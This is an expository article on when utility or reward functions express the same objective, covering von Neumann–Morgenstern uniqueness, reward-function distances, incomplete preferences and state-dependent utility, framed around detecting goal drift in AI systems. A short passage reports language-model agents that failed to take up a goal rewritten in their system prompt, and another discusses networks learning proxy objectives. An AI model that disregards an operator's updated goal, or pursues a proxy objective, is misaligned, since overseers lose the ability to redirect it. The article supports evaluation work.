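# When two utility or reward functions count as the same objective

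## Objectives, rewards and what it means to call two of them the same

An objective is what an agent acts to maximise, such as profit for a firm in an economics textbook or the score for a program learning a video game. Decision theory, economics and reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards) all represent objectives as functions that assign numbers to things. Two functions with quite different numbers can express the same objective, and each field has exact rules for telling when they do.

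Those rules are useful in practice because AI systems change after release. A developer updates a model, or an agent keeps storing memories from its work, and someone responsible for the system wants to know whether it still pursues the same objective. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that current testing lacks a criterion for goal drift, in which an agent gradually departs from its assigned goal. They point out that an agent that keeps its memory is a different test article from one week to the next, even when nobody has declared a change. In one of their examples, a system reorders priorities across several levels of command, and the reordered list looks the same whether the system took in new intelligence or misread the commander's intent.

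The EU's AI Act raises a related question because it defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider's initial conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) treats an agent's continued learning after deployment as a possible case. But the intended purpose is the one the provider writes down, which may differ from what the system actually pursues.

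Observing a system's behaviour does not settle whether its objective has stayed the same, because either can change without the other. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an agent that is still learning how to do well by a fixed reward function. They give the example of a film viewer who tries a range of genres before settling on thrillers, changing choices while keeping the same objective. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports the opposite case. Researchers had language-model agents pursue one goal in a simulation, then rewrote the goal in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives. Two of the models, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, consistently failed to take up the new goal, and the experiment did not establish whether they had missed the change or disregarded it.

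### Utility, reward and return

A utility function gives each outcome a number, and the agent prefers the option with the higher expected utility, which is the average of these numbers weighted by probability. An even chance between an outcome worth 10 and one worth 0 has an expected utility of 5, so the agent prefers it to a certain outcome worth 4. Such preferences determine the numbers except for the choice of zero point and unit.

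Reinforcement learning deals with sequences of decisions, and its standard model is the Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a probability for each starting state, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action.

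The reward function R(s, a, s′) gives a number to each step, that is, to taking action a in state s and landing in state s′. The discount factor, gamma, lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks a reward for every step it lies in the future. The return of one course of events is the discounted sum of its rewards:

R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + gamma · R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + gamma² · R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, and there may be more than one. The policy order ranks all policies by expected return. Gamma is part of the objective because changing it can change which policy is optimal, even when the rewards stay the same.

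Utility and reward functions are closely related. In the analogy Skalse and Abate (2024) draw in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a whole course of events corresponds to an outcome, its return to utility, and a policy to a lottery over courses of events. The analogy is imperfect because some of these lotteries do not correspond to any policy the agent could follow in a given environment.

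Suppose an agent can get from a start state to an end state by two routes. The direct route takes one step and gives a reward of 1. The other route goes through a halfway state, with a reward of 0 for the first step and 1.5 for the second. There are no rewards after the end state. With gamma at 0.9, the return is 1 for the direct route and 0 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 for the halfway route, so the best policy goes through the halfway state.

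### Why comparing the numbers fails

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives a short argument against comparing two reward functions by their L2 distance, the obvious measure of how far apart their numbers lie. If each function is treated as a list of numbers, the L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries. The two routes illustrate the argument, with R as the original reward function.

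| Reward function | Direct road | First leg | Second leg | Return, direct | Return, halfway | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.35 | halfway |
| 1,000 × R | 1,000 | 0 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 1,350 | halfway |
| 0.001 × R | 0.001 | 0 | 0.0015 | 0.001 | 0.00135 | halfway |
| −0.001 × R | −0.001 | 0 | −0.0015 | −0.001 | −0.00135 | direct |

The L2 distance between R and 1,000 × R is about 1,801, yet an agent maximising either one behaves identically. The distance between 0.001 × R and −0.001 × R is only about 0.0036, yet an agent maximising the second does the opposite of one maximising the first. Multiplying any reward function by a positive constant keeps the policy order, however large the constant. Flipping the sign reverses the order, however small the rewards, unless all policies tied to begin with. So the distance between two versions of a reward function,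 whether large or tiny, is no evidence of whether the objective has changed.

### The same with respect to what

The L2 distance counts every numerical difference between two reward functions, including differences that don't affect what the agent does. Before comparing objectives, we therefore have to decide which of their consequences matter. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) formalise this choice in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They use a function f that takes a reward function and returns some object of interest, such as the best policy. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are then equivalent if f(R₁) = f(R₂). An invariance is a change to the reward function that leaves the output of f the same. If f returns the policy order, multiplying the reward by 1,000 is an invariance, but multiplying it by −1 is not, unless all policies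 tie.

Any choice of f produces an equivalence relation. Every reward function is equivalent to itself; if R₁ is equivalent to R₂, then R₂ is equivalent to R₁; and if R₁ is equivalent to R₂ and R₂ to R₃, then R₁ is equivalent to R₃. The relation therefore sorts all reward functions into separate groups, called equivalence classes. The third property is useful for a system that changes often, because if each of a hundred updates keeps the objective in its class, the final objective is equivalent to the original. Updates that only keep the objective nearly the same don't guarantee this, since a hundred small differences can add up to a large one.

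Four choices of what to preserve cover most of the literature:

- the best policy here, in one environment with known transition probabilities;
- the best policy everywhere, whatever the transition probabilities;
- the ranking of all policies, including the bad ones;
- the choices observed, meaning whatever the agent actually did on some record.

A stricter equivalence condition gives a smaller equivalence class. In the two-route world, a reward function consists of three numbers, x for the direct road, y for the first leg and z for the second. The halfway route stays best as long as y + 0.9z exceeds x, and half of all possible triples satisfy that. If each route must keep its exact return, x must equal 1 and y + 0.9z must equal 1.35, which leaves a single line of triples, including (1, 0, 1.5) and (1, 0.45, 1). Moving along that line shifts reward from one leg to the other, which is a simple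 case of potential shaping.

Skalse and colleagues also have a general rule that if g can be computed from f, requiring two reward functions to have the same f is at least as strict as requiring them to have the same g. This is because any change to the reward that preserves f also preserves g. For example, the ordering of policies determines which are best, so two reward functions that order policies the same way in an environment have the same best policies there.

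The converse fails, but the example of the two routes can't show this. The agent there decides only how often to take the halfway route, so two reward functions that agree on the single best route agree on the whole ranking. With a third option, they can agree on the best one and rank the other two differently. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to rank A first, C second and B last. While A is reachable, the agent goes there and looks reliable. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

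Two reward functions can rank all policies the same way in one environment but differently in another. Suppose a second reward function gives 1 on the direct road, 1.2 on the first leg of the halfway route and 0.5 on the second. The halfway route then returns 1.2 + 0.45 = 1.65, so it is still best and the ranking is the same as under R. If a barrier closes the second leg, an agent that reaches the halfway state stays there and receives no further reward. The direct road is now better under R, with a return of 1 against 0, but going to the halfway state is better under the second function, with a return of 1.2 against 1.

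Skalse and Abate give a more drastic case, in which two reward functions are equivalent in one environment and exact opposites in another. Their agent moves about a slippery grid, where each action takes it in the intended direction or along one of the two neighbouring diagonals, each with probability 1/3. For example, suppose the first reward function gives 1 for any move with a rightward part and −1 for any move with a leftward part. The second gives −1 for a move straight right and 2 for each rightward diagonal, with the signs reversed on the left. Both give 0 for moves straight up or down. On the slippery grid, choosing "right" gives an average reward of 1 under either function, because (1 + 1 + 1)/3 and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 are equal, and the other three actions match as well. Without the slipperiness, "right" gives 1 under the first function and −1 under the second.

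The four demands therefore do not form a single order from weakest to strictest. Requiring two reward functions to rank policies the same way in one environment is stricter than requiring them to share a best policy there, but it does not guarantee that they share a best policy in another environment. Researchers have made different choices for different purposes. Two well-known distances between reward functions differ in this way. EPIC, which Gleave and colleagues introduced, ignores an environment's transition probabilities, while STARC depends on them and is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank policies the same way in that environment.

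Observed choices usually constrain the reward function least. A single trip by the halfway route is consistent with any reward function under which that route is at least as good as the direct road. One more observation can narrow the possibilities considerably. If the agent takes the direct road once the barrier is up, that rules out the function that gave a reward of 1.2 for the first leg.

The kind of data available limits how strict a standard of agreement anyone can check. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare several standards, from a weak one that requires only the same best action to a strong one that requires the full reward values. They assume a learner whose average shortfall from the best possible reward shrinks to zero over time. An observer who watches such a learner's actions can always meet the weak standard in the long run. For the strong standard, they prove that every prediction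 method has some learner on which its average error does not shrink to zero.

### Where the objective is

All of this assumes there are two functions to compare. In the simplest case, a programmer has written the objective in code, and the system uses it to choose what to do. A planning program for the two routes would contain three rewards and a value of gamma. Comparing two versions means opening both files and applying the chosen criterion.

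In other systems the objective is a separate reward model, a neural network that has learned from human judgements or demonstrations to score steps. Nobody can read the objective off the network's internal numbers, but anyone with access can feed it a step and record the score, so the function can be compared with others. Distances between reward functions were designed for this situation. Gleave and colleagues start from tasks whose reward is too complex to write by hand, and *STARC* is meant to measure how far a learned reward function lies from the true one. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that a true reward function is seldom available outside benchmarks, but the same calculation can compare two learned models, such as last month's reward model and this month's.

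Many systems consist only of a policy network, which takes in a situation and outputs an action or a probability for each action, with no separate objective. A deployed language model is one example. A reward model may have scored its answers during training, but the network runs without it. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, note that once training is over, a network's output no longer depends on the objective used to train it. Two versions of a network trained on the same reward function may therefore pursue different things.

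Their example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" assign the same reward throughout training, so training cannot distinguish them. They assign different rewards in a maze with blue doors and some red objects, where reaching a blue door satisfies only the first.

The network may also have no internal objective. Hubinger and colleagues separate the objective that a system represents and uses internally, if there is one, from the objective its behaviour appears to serve. Every system has an objective of the second kind, since even a bottle cap maximises the function that assigns 1 to whatever a bottle cap does and 0 to anything else. If that sort of function counted, every change in a system's behaviour would be a change of objective, and the film viewer who settles on thrillers would have acquired new values. To apply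 any of the criteria to a policy network, someone must first construct a reward or utility function from its choices or output probabilities, so the verdict depends on the assumptions behind that construction as well as on the network.

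## Utility functions that differ only in zero point and unit

The simplest written objective is a utility function over a fixed list of outcomes. Two such functions express the same objective when multiplying every utility in one by the same positive number and then adding the same constant produces the other. This operation is called a positive affine transformation. The rule comes from a theorem about gambles that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

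### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The agent in the theorem chooses between lotteries. A lottery gives each outcome a probability, and a certain outcome is a lottery that gives it probability 1. Prizes can be lotteries too, in which case only the overall probabilities count. An agent "weakly prefers" one lottery to another if it finds it at least as good, and it is indifferent if this holds in both directions. There are four axioms:

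- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other.
- Transitivity: if it weakly prefers L to M and M to N, it weakly prefers L to N.
- Continuity: if it weakly prefers L to M and M to N, there is some probability p at which it is indifferent between M and a lottery that gives L with probability p and N otherwise.
- Independence: it weakly prefers L to M exactly when it weakly prefers "L with probability p, otherwise N" to "M with probability p, otherwise N", for any N and any p above zero.

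For a finite list of outcomes, an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks all lotteries as the agent does. That function is unique up to positive affine transformation.

The "exactly when" in the independence axiom is needed. An agent might consider any chance of a prize, however small, as good as a certain prize. Mixing in a third lottery never reverses this agent's preferences, but it can turn a strict preference into a tie. No utility function fits the agent, because expected utility rises with every increase in the chance of the prize.

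An agent that breaks the axioms has no utility function of this kind, so the rule does not apply to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) discusses doubts about all four axioms. Many people reject continuity at first because they think they would refuse any gamble between death and a gain of $10, yet they would cross a street to pick up a $10 note despite the small risk of being killed.

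The best-known difficulty for independence is a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais introduced. In the encyclopedia's version, a draw from 100 tickets decides the prize. People first choose between $2,400 for certain and a lottery that pays nothing on one ticket, $2,500 on 33 tickets and $2,400 on the other 66. Many take the certain sum. They then choose again, but both options now pay nothing on those 66 tickets. Many switch to the option with the $2,500 prize. No utility function allows both choices, because the first requires 0.34 · u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 · u($2,500) + 0.01 · u($0), and the second requires it to be smaller.

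The theorem also takes the probabilities as given. Most agents have to estimate them, so their choices reflect their beliefs as well as their values.

### Why nothing else is free

The uniqueness proof starts from the agent's preferences alone. Suppose there are finitely many outcomes and the agent is not indifferent between all of them. Pick an outcome that it finds at least as good as every other and call it "best", then pick one that it finds no better than any other and call it "worst". By continuity, each outcome X has a probability p(X) at which the agent is indifferent between getting X for certain and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p(X) and the worst otherwise. This probability is unique because independence makes a higher chance of the best outcome strictly better.

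Now let u be any utility function that represents these preferences. Indifference means equal expected utility, so

u(X) = p(X) · u(best) + (1 − p(X)) · u(worst).

Choosing u(best) and u(worst) amounts to choosing a unit and a zero point, and after that p(X) fixes the utility of every other outcome. If v is another utility function for the same preferences, it satisfies the same equation with the same p(X). Solving the equation for p(X) and substituting the result into the one for v gives

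v(X) = a · u(X) + b,

where a = (v(best) − v(worst)) / (u(best) − u(worst)) and b = v(worst) − a · u(worst). Both differences are positive, so a is positive too. In the other direction, the expected value of a · u + b is a times the expected value of u, plus b, because probabilities add up to 1. A positive a and a constant b therefore leave the ranking of every lottery as it was.

The same probabilities show that a utility function exists. Let u(X) = p(X), so that the best outcome gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Independence lets us replace each prize in a lottery with the best-or-worst gamble that the agent finds equally good. The lottery then reduces to a single best-or-worst gamble, in which the chance of the best outcome is the expected value of u. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) formalises both existence and uniqueness in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of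 a proof.

*Expected Utility* (Denti, 2015) proves uniqueness from any two options that the agent does not find equally good, so the two reference outcomes don't have to be the best and the worst. Suppose X is better than Y, and a new outcome Z is better than both. If the agent is indifferent between X and a lottery that gives Z with probability q and Y otherwise, then Z is 1/q times as far above Y as X is. At q = 0.5, Z is twice as far above Y. So a new outcome can go on the existing scale without remeasuring the old ones.

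All these transformations preserve the ratio of any two utility differences, such as (u(X) − u(Y)) / (u(Z) − u(W)), because subtraction removes b and division removes a. Similarly, if one temperature interval is twice as long as another in Celsius, it is also twice as long in Fahrenheit. In a holiday example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. The utilities of Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff can be 0, 0.75 and 1, or equally well 1, 4 and 5, since both put Bangkok three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

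For n outcomes, the best outcome, the worst outcome, and n − 2 probabilities for the others fully determine the objective. Two versions of an agent that agree on these have the same objective in the sense of the theorem, even if their designers assigned different utility numbers.

### Why the ranking of outcomes is not enough

A project can finish in full and on time (A), partly succeed (B) or fail (C). The utility function u assigns these outcomes the values 1, 0.6 and 0. The table compares u with two functions derived from it.

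| Utility function | A | B | C | Even chance of A or C | B or the even chance? | Chance of A that makes the gamble as good as B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | B | 0.6 |
| 10u − 3 | 7 | 3 | −3 | 2 | B | 0.6 |
| u² | 1 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.5 | the even chance | 0.36 |

The functions u and 10u − 3 lead to the same choices among all lotteries. Suppose u is 1 for A, 0.6 for B and 0 for C. If a lottery gives A, B and C with probabilities p, q and r, its expected value under 10u − 3 is 7p + 3q − 3r. Since p, q and r add up to 1, this equals 10(p + 0.6q) − 3, which is ten times the expected value of u, minus 3.

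If an agent assigns utility 1 to full success, 0.6 to partial success and 0 to failure, squaring these utilities preserves their order. An agent with the squared utilities therefore makes the same choices as the original when every option is certain. But if the choice is between partial success and an even gamble on full success or failure, the original agent takes partial success and the other takes the gamble. They disagree whenever the gamble's chance of full success is between 0.36 and 0.6. An audit that only compared how the agents rank outcomes would miss this difference in their attitude to risk.

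Economists call a utility function ordinal if only the order of its numbers carries information. Any increasing transformation, including squaring when no utility is negative, gives another ordinal utility function for the same ranking. A cardinal utility function also carries information about the relative size of the gaps between utilities, which only positive affine transformations preserve. If every option has a certain result, ordinal utilities are enough to determine the agent's choice. If the options involve risk, comparing expected ordinal utilities is meaningless, because an increasing transformation can reverse the comparison.

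A quick test of the cardinal standard is to rescale both functions so that the worst outcome gets 0 and the best gets 1, then compare them. For (7, 3, −3), adding 3 gives (10, 6, 0), and dividing by 10 gives back (1, 0.6, 0). The rescaled functions must match exactly, so (1, 0.59, 0) is a different objective from u, even though the two disagree on choices between B and a gamble on A or C only when the chance of A is between 0.59 and 0.6.

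### Caring less about everything

Halving u gives (0.5, 0.3, 0), and subtracting 100 from u gives (−99, −99.4, −100). Both are the same objective as u by the theorem. Yet it seems possible to describe them as real changes, since an agent might come to care half as much about everything or to regard every possible outcome as terrible.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two people who share all their preferences, including those over lotteries. Three holidays might range from a living hell to a dream come true for one of them, and from bad to quite bad for the other. No choice between the holidays, or between lotteries over them, would reveal the difference. The same holds for one agent at two dates, so even if its utility functions in January and June agree, that is no evidence that it cares as strongly in June as it did in January.

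Whether anything has changed in such a case depends on what a preference is. Many economists take preferences to represent only choices or dispositions to choose. On that view, an agent whose choices all stay the same has the same preferences, and "half as much" describes only the notation. The encyclopedia entry *Utility, Von Neumann-Morgenstern* reads the theorem narrowly, saying that the utility is cardinal because it is a linear transformation of the probabilities in the lotteries, and is not cardinal in any other context. Von Neumann and Morgenstern similarly wrote that they had practically defined utility as the thing whose expected value it is legitimate to calculate.

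According to the Stanford entry, most philosophers and decision theorists instead think of a preference as a judgement that explains choices and is distinct from them. Strength of preference could then be real but unmeasured, since two different states of mind could produce identical choices. Measuring it would require an assumption from outside the theorem, such as the example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* of a privileged option with a utility of exactly zero. With that zero fixed, it would make sense to call A twice as good as B, and adding a constant to every utility would change such ratios. The unit would still be arbitrary, so halving every utility would remain undetectable.

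The dispute over whether utility functions that differ only in zero point and unit count as the same objective does not affect predictions of which lotteries an agent will choose. It does matter to anyone who wants to know how much the agent stands to gain or lose, which the uniqueness theorem does not address.

### Where the scale does matter

The scale of a utility function stops being arbitrary when the function is one term in a sum. Suppose an agent maximises a + b, where a measures progress on its task and b measures how well it respects the limits its operator has set. Doubling b on its own changes nothing about how b ranks lotteries. Doubling it inside the sum can change what the agent does:

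| Plan | a | b | a + b | a + 2b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Careful | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6 |

The agent chooses the fast plan under a + b and the careful plan under a + 2b. The two sums are different objectives except in special cases, such as when b is the same for every outcome. Adding a constant to b does not change the objective, because it adds the same constant to the sum. Multiplying both terms by the same positive number does not change it either, so only the ratio of the two units matters.

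Anyone comparing two versions of an objective with several parts has to compare the totals. If a developer replaces one component and checks only that component, a doubled version will pass, even though doubling it shifts the balance between the parts.

The same arithmetic suggests why losing interest usually does show in behaviour. Suppose the agent has u = (1, 0.6, 0), and getting A instead of B takes effort that lowers its utility by 0.3. A is then worth 0.7 overall, which is more than B's 0.6, so the agent makes the effort. If u halves while the penalty for effort stays at 0.3, A is worth 0.2 overall and B is worth 0.3, so the agent settles for B. Its choice changes because it cares half as much about outcomes but just as much about effort, which changes the ratio between the two. If its dislike of effort had also halved, its choices would have stayed the same.

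Sums of utilities across agents have the same problem. If two people both have u = (1, 0.6, 0), giving A to one and B to the other produces a total of 1.6, whichever person gets A. Multiplying the second person's utilities by 10 doesn't change that person's choices, but the total becomes 10.6 if the second person gets A and 7 if the first does. The theorem doesn't determine which scale to use, so comparing totals requires a further assumption about the units.

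### Outcomes the agent did not previously distinguish

So far both utility functions have covered the same outcomes, but a system that learns may start to distinguish outcomes it used to treat as one. Suppose the agent's earlier function gave every partial success, B, a utility of 0.6. The agent now splits B into B₁, where the project finishes late, and B₂, where it finishes on time but incomplete, and gives A, B₁, B₂ and C the utilities 1, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.

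If the earlier agent was indifferent between B₁ and B₂, the new agent has not merely refined the old preferences. Unless an agent was indifferent between all options, it cannot break a tie without also reversing some strict preference. This follows from Denti's proof that if one expected-utility preference preserves every weak preference of another, it is either identical to the other or indifferent between all options. In the example, the old agent preferred B₂, with utility 0.6, to a gamble that gives a 55% chance of A and otherwise C. The new agent prefers the gamble, because its expected utility is 0.55 and B₂'s utility is now only 0.5.

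A more lenient comparison treats the earlier agent's B as a mixture of the two kinds of partial success. If the two kinds were equally likely, their new utilities average 0.6, and all the agent's old choices between A, B and C stay the same. If three quarters of partial successes were merely late, the average is 0.65, and some of those choices change. So whether the two utility functions count as the same objective depends on an assumption about what B used to stand for, and the functions themselves don't specify this.

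Describing outcomes more finely can also hide real changes of objective. Some philosophers argue that preferences may depend on which feature stands out in a comparison, such as speed for one pair of cars and safety for another, and that such preferences need not be transitive. John Broome replies, according to the Stanford entry, that if the context affects how the agent perceives an option, the description of the option should include the context. This is a reasonable defence of transitivity, but without some limit it would allow any change of objective to be redescribed as no change. An agent that chose B on Monday and refused it on Tuesday could have had one utility function throughout, defined over "B on Monday" and "B on Tuesday". Comparing objectives over time therefore requires a list of outcomes that stays fixed for reasons independent of the agent's choices.

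### Incomplete preferences

The completeness axiom requires an agent to be able to compare any two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether an agent should be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching the age of sixty. Robert Aumann gave the first systematic treatment of expected utility without this axiom in 1962. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) recalls his view that completeness is "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint".

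An agent with gaps in its preferences needs a set of utility functions in place of a single one. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, prove the general result, the expected multi-utility theorem. They keep transitivity and independence, require that each lottery is at least as good as itself, and strengthen continuity slightly, so that weak preferences survive when both lotteries approach a limit. Preferences over lotteries meet these conditions if and only if there is a closed and convex set U of continuous utility functions such that

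the agent weakly prefers p to q exactly when the expected value of u is at least as high under p as under q, for every u in U.

The theorem covers any finite set of outcomes and, more generally, any compact metric space of outcomes. One lottery ranks above another only if no utility function in the set gives the other lottery a higher expected utility.

Suppose the committee has two members, which assign A, B and C the utilities (1, 0.6, 0) and (1, 0.36, 0). The committee chooses a gamble between A and C over a certain B if the chance of A is at least 0.6, and chooses B if the chance is 0.36 or less. In between, the members disagree and the committee has no preference. Adding (1, 0.5, 0) as a third member changes nothing, because it is a weighted average of the other two and so ranks one option above another only when at least one of them does.

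Different sets of utility functions can therefore express the same objective. Each set U generates a collection containing every sum of its members with non-negative weights, plus any constant, and all limits of such functions. By the uniqueness clause, two sets represent the same preferences if and only if they generate the same collection. When U has a single member u, the collection consists of the functions a · u + b with a at least zero, so the condition reduces to the ordinary rule.

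Dubra and colleagues prove this geometrically. If a function v belongs to one enlarged set but not the other, a plane separates v from the enlarged set that lacks it. They use that plane to construct two lotteries that v ranks one way and every function in the other set ranks the opposite way or as a tie, so the two sets cannot represent the same preferences. For finite sets over finitely many outcomes, comparing two objectives is a routine calculation that checks whether each member of either set is a non-negative combination of the other set's members, plus a constant.

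Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, proves a similar theorem, with the same kind of uniqueness, for lotteries with finitely many possible prizes drawn from a finite or countably infinite set. He shows that the theorem fails for uncountable sets of prizes, because some preferences satisfy his axioms but have no such set of utility functions. Aryal (2025), in *Coordinate-free utility theory*, does not use lotteries and treats the complete set of utility functions compatible with an agent's preferences as the agent's utility. With finitely many alternatives, finitely many linear inequalities describe that set, so standard optimisation software can handle it.

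Incomplete preferences make change over time harder to judge. An agent with the two-member committee has no preference between B and an even chance of A or C. Forced to choose, it may take B one day and the gamble the next while its objective stays the same. It may also become more decisive, say by settling on (1, 0.5, 0) alone. That counts as a new objective under the uniqueness clause, even though it preserves every preference the agent had before and only fills the gaps. An agent with complete preferences could not change its objective this way. A single utility function fitted to forced choices would hide the difference because, as Dubra and colleagues point out, nobody can recover the original incomplete preferences from one function that merely agrees with them.

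## Telling a change of values from a change of beliefs

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem takes probabilities as given, but an agent that learns revises its probabilities. Its choices can change while its utility function stays the same.

Suppose a delivery agent chooses between a short mountain pass and a long valley road. Getting over the pass has utility 1, getting stuck there in snow has utility 0, and the valley road has utility 0.6 in any weather. The agent at first puts the chance of snow at 0.3, so the pass has an expected utility of 0.7 and the agent takes it. A forecast then raises the agent's estimate to 0.5. The expected utility of the pass falls to 0.5, so the agent takes the valley road.

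Someone who saw only the switch could instead think that the agent still puts the chance of snow at 0.3 but now values the valley road at 0.75. An observer could test between the two explanations by offering the agent a choice between winning a prize if it snows and winning the same prize with a 40% chance from a lottery machine. The agent will bet on snow if its belief has changed and pick the machine if its values have. The test works only if the prize is worth as much to the agent in snow as in clear weather, which is hard to check.

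### Savage's theorem

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage built a general theory on bets of this kind. It has states, which are features of the world that the agent is uncertain about and can't control, and outcomes, which are what the agent cares about. An act assigns an outcome to every state. "Take the pass" assigns a quick trip to clear weather and a stranded van to snow. The agent has preferences over all possible acts. If these satisfy Savage's axioms, there is exactly one probability function P, and a utility function u that is unique up to positive affine transformation, such that the agent prefers whichever act f has the higher

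U(f) = sum over states s of P(s) · u(f(s)).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the axioms in full. Some resemble the axioms for lotteries. Preferences must be complete and transitive, and if two acts have the same outcome in some states, that shared outcome must not affect which act the agent prefers. Two further axioms connect choices to beliefs. State Neutrality requires the agent to rank outcomes the same way whichever state is actual. P4 requires that if the agent would rather stake one prize on snow than on rain, it would do the same with any other prize. The agent must also prefer some act to another, and it must be possible to divide the states into events as improbable as we like, for example by adding coin tosses.

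The proof derives the agent's beliefs from its preferences between bets. If the agent would rather win a prize on event E than on event F, it considers E more probable, and P4 ensures that this order doesn't depend on the prize. Coin tosses turn the order into numbers. Ten tosses of a coin that the agent considers fair have 1,024 equally probable sequences. If the agent prefers a bet on snow to a bet on 307 of them, but prefers a bet on 308 of them to a bet on snow, its probability of snow is between 307/1,024 and 308/1,024, or about 0.3. More tosses narrow the interval towards a single number. Once events have probabilities, acts can be treated as lotteries, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives u.

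This seems to solve the problem, because someone could work out P and u from an agent's preferences in January and again in June, and see which of the two has changed.

### The same choices from different beliefs

P is unique only if each outcome has the same utility in every state. The axioms don't require this, since State Neutrality concerns only how the agent ranks outcomes. In the table, one agent gives clear weather and snow a probability of 0.5 each. The other gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and its utilities are 0.625 times the first agent's in clear weather and 2.5 times in snow.

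| Act | 50–50 agent: utility in clear, in snow | Expected utility | 80–20 agent: utility in clear, in snow | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on clear weather | 10, 0 | 5 | 6.25, 0 | 5 |
| Bet on snow | 0, 8 | 4 | 0, 20 | 4 |
| Sure payment | 6, 6 | 6 | 3.75, 15 | 6 |

The multipliers are 0.5/0.8 and 0.5/0.2. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives the general formula. P can be replaced with any other probabilities Q that give every state a positive probability, if the utilities in each state s are multiplied by P(s)/Q(s). The original utilities are then weighted by Q(s) · P(s)/Q(s) = P(s), so every act keeps the same expected utility. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, points out that the rescaled version satisfies all of Savage's axioms whenever the original does. Both versions describe the same preferences, so no choice between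 acts can show which is correct.

A theorem of Tsakas's implies that the preferences determine the product P(s) · u(outcome in s) for each state, up to one positive multiplier shared by all the states and a separate additive constant for each. This criterion is looser than the affine one, because each state has its own zero point and an increase in a state's probability can cancel a decrease in its utilities.

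Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane made the difficulty widely known in "State-dependent utilities" (1990), with an argument about currencies. In Baccelli's version, the exchange rate between two currencies depends on an event. Suppose a euro will be worth one dollar if the government wins an election and two dollars if it loses. Suppose also that an agent values money in proportion to its amount, and is indifferent between winning a dollar if the government wins and winning a dollar if it loses. If a dollar has the same utility either way, the agent considers the two results equally likely. But the agent must also be indifferent between two euros if the government wins and one euro if it loses, since both are worth two dollars. If a euro has the same utility either way, the agent gives the government a 1/3 chance of winning. Both readings use a utility function that ignores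 the state, so insisting on such a function doesn't settle what the agent believes. That depends on whether "the same outcome" means the same number of dollars or of euros.

Robert Aumann raised the problem with Savage in a 1971 letter, published as Aumann (1987), *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. Tsakas adapts an example from their correspondence. A man is paralysed and may or may not recover within a year. His wife is indifferent about paying $10,000 for insurance that pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover. If a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovering, since 0.9 × $10,000 equals 0.1 × $90,000. But she may value money more if he recovers and they can spend it together. If a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her in that case, the same indifference means she thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering. Savage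 agreed that the problem was serious, but wrote, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along".

One apparent remedy is to include the state in the description of the outcome. If lemonade is better on hot days, the outcome becomes "lemonade in hot weather", which has a single utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this causes trouble because Savage's theorem requires preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states, including an act that delivers "lemonade in hot weather" when it is cold.

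### Richer evidence about beliefs

An agent that can influence which state comes about reveals more than one that can only bet. Suppose both agents in the table hold the sure payment, and each can make snow more likely by 0.1. The 50–50 agent gains nothing by doing so, because its utility is 6 in any weather, but the 80–20 agent gains 0.1 × (15 − 3.75) = 1.125. Baccelli, developing an idea of the economist Jacques Drèze, proves that an agent's choices can reveal its beliefs completely if it can shift the probabilities in enough independent ways. His proof assumes that exerting influence either doesn't reduce the agent's utility or reduces it by the same amount however the agent does it, and that the utility weight of a state doesn't vary with the act chosen.

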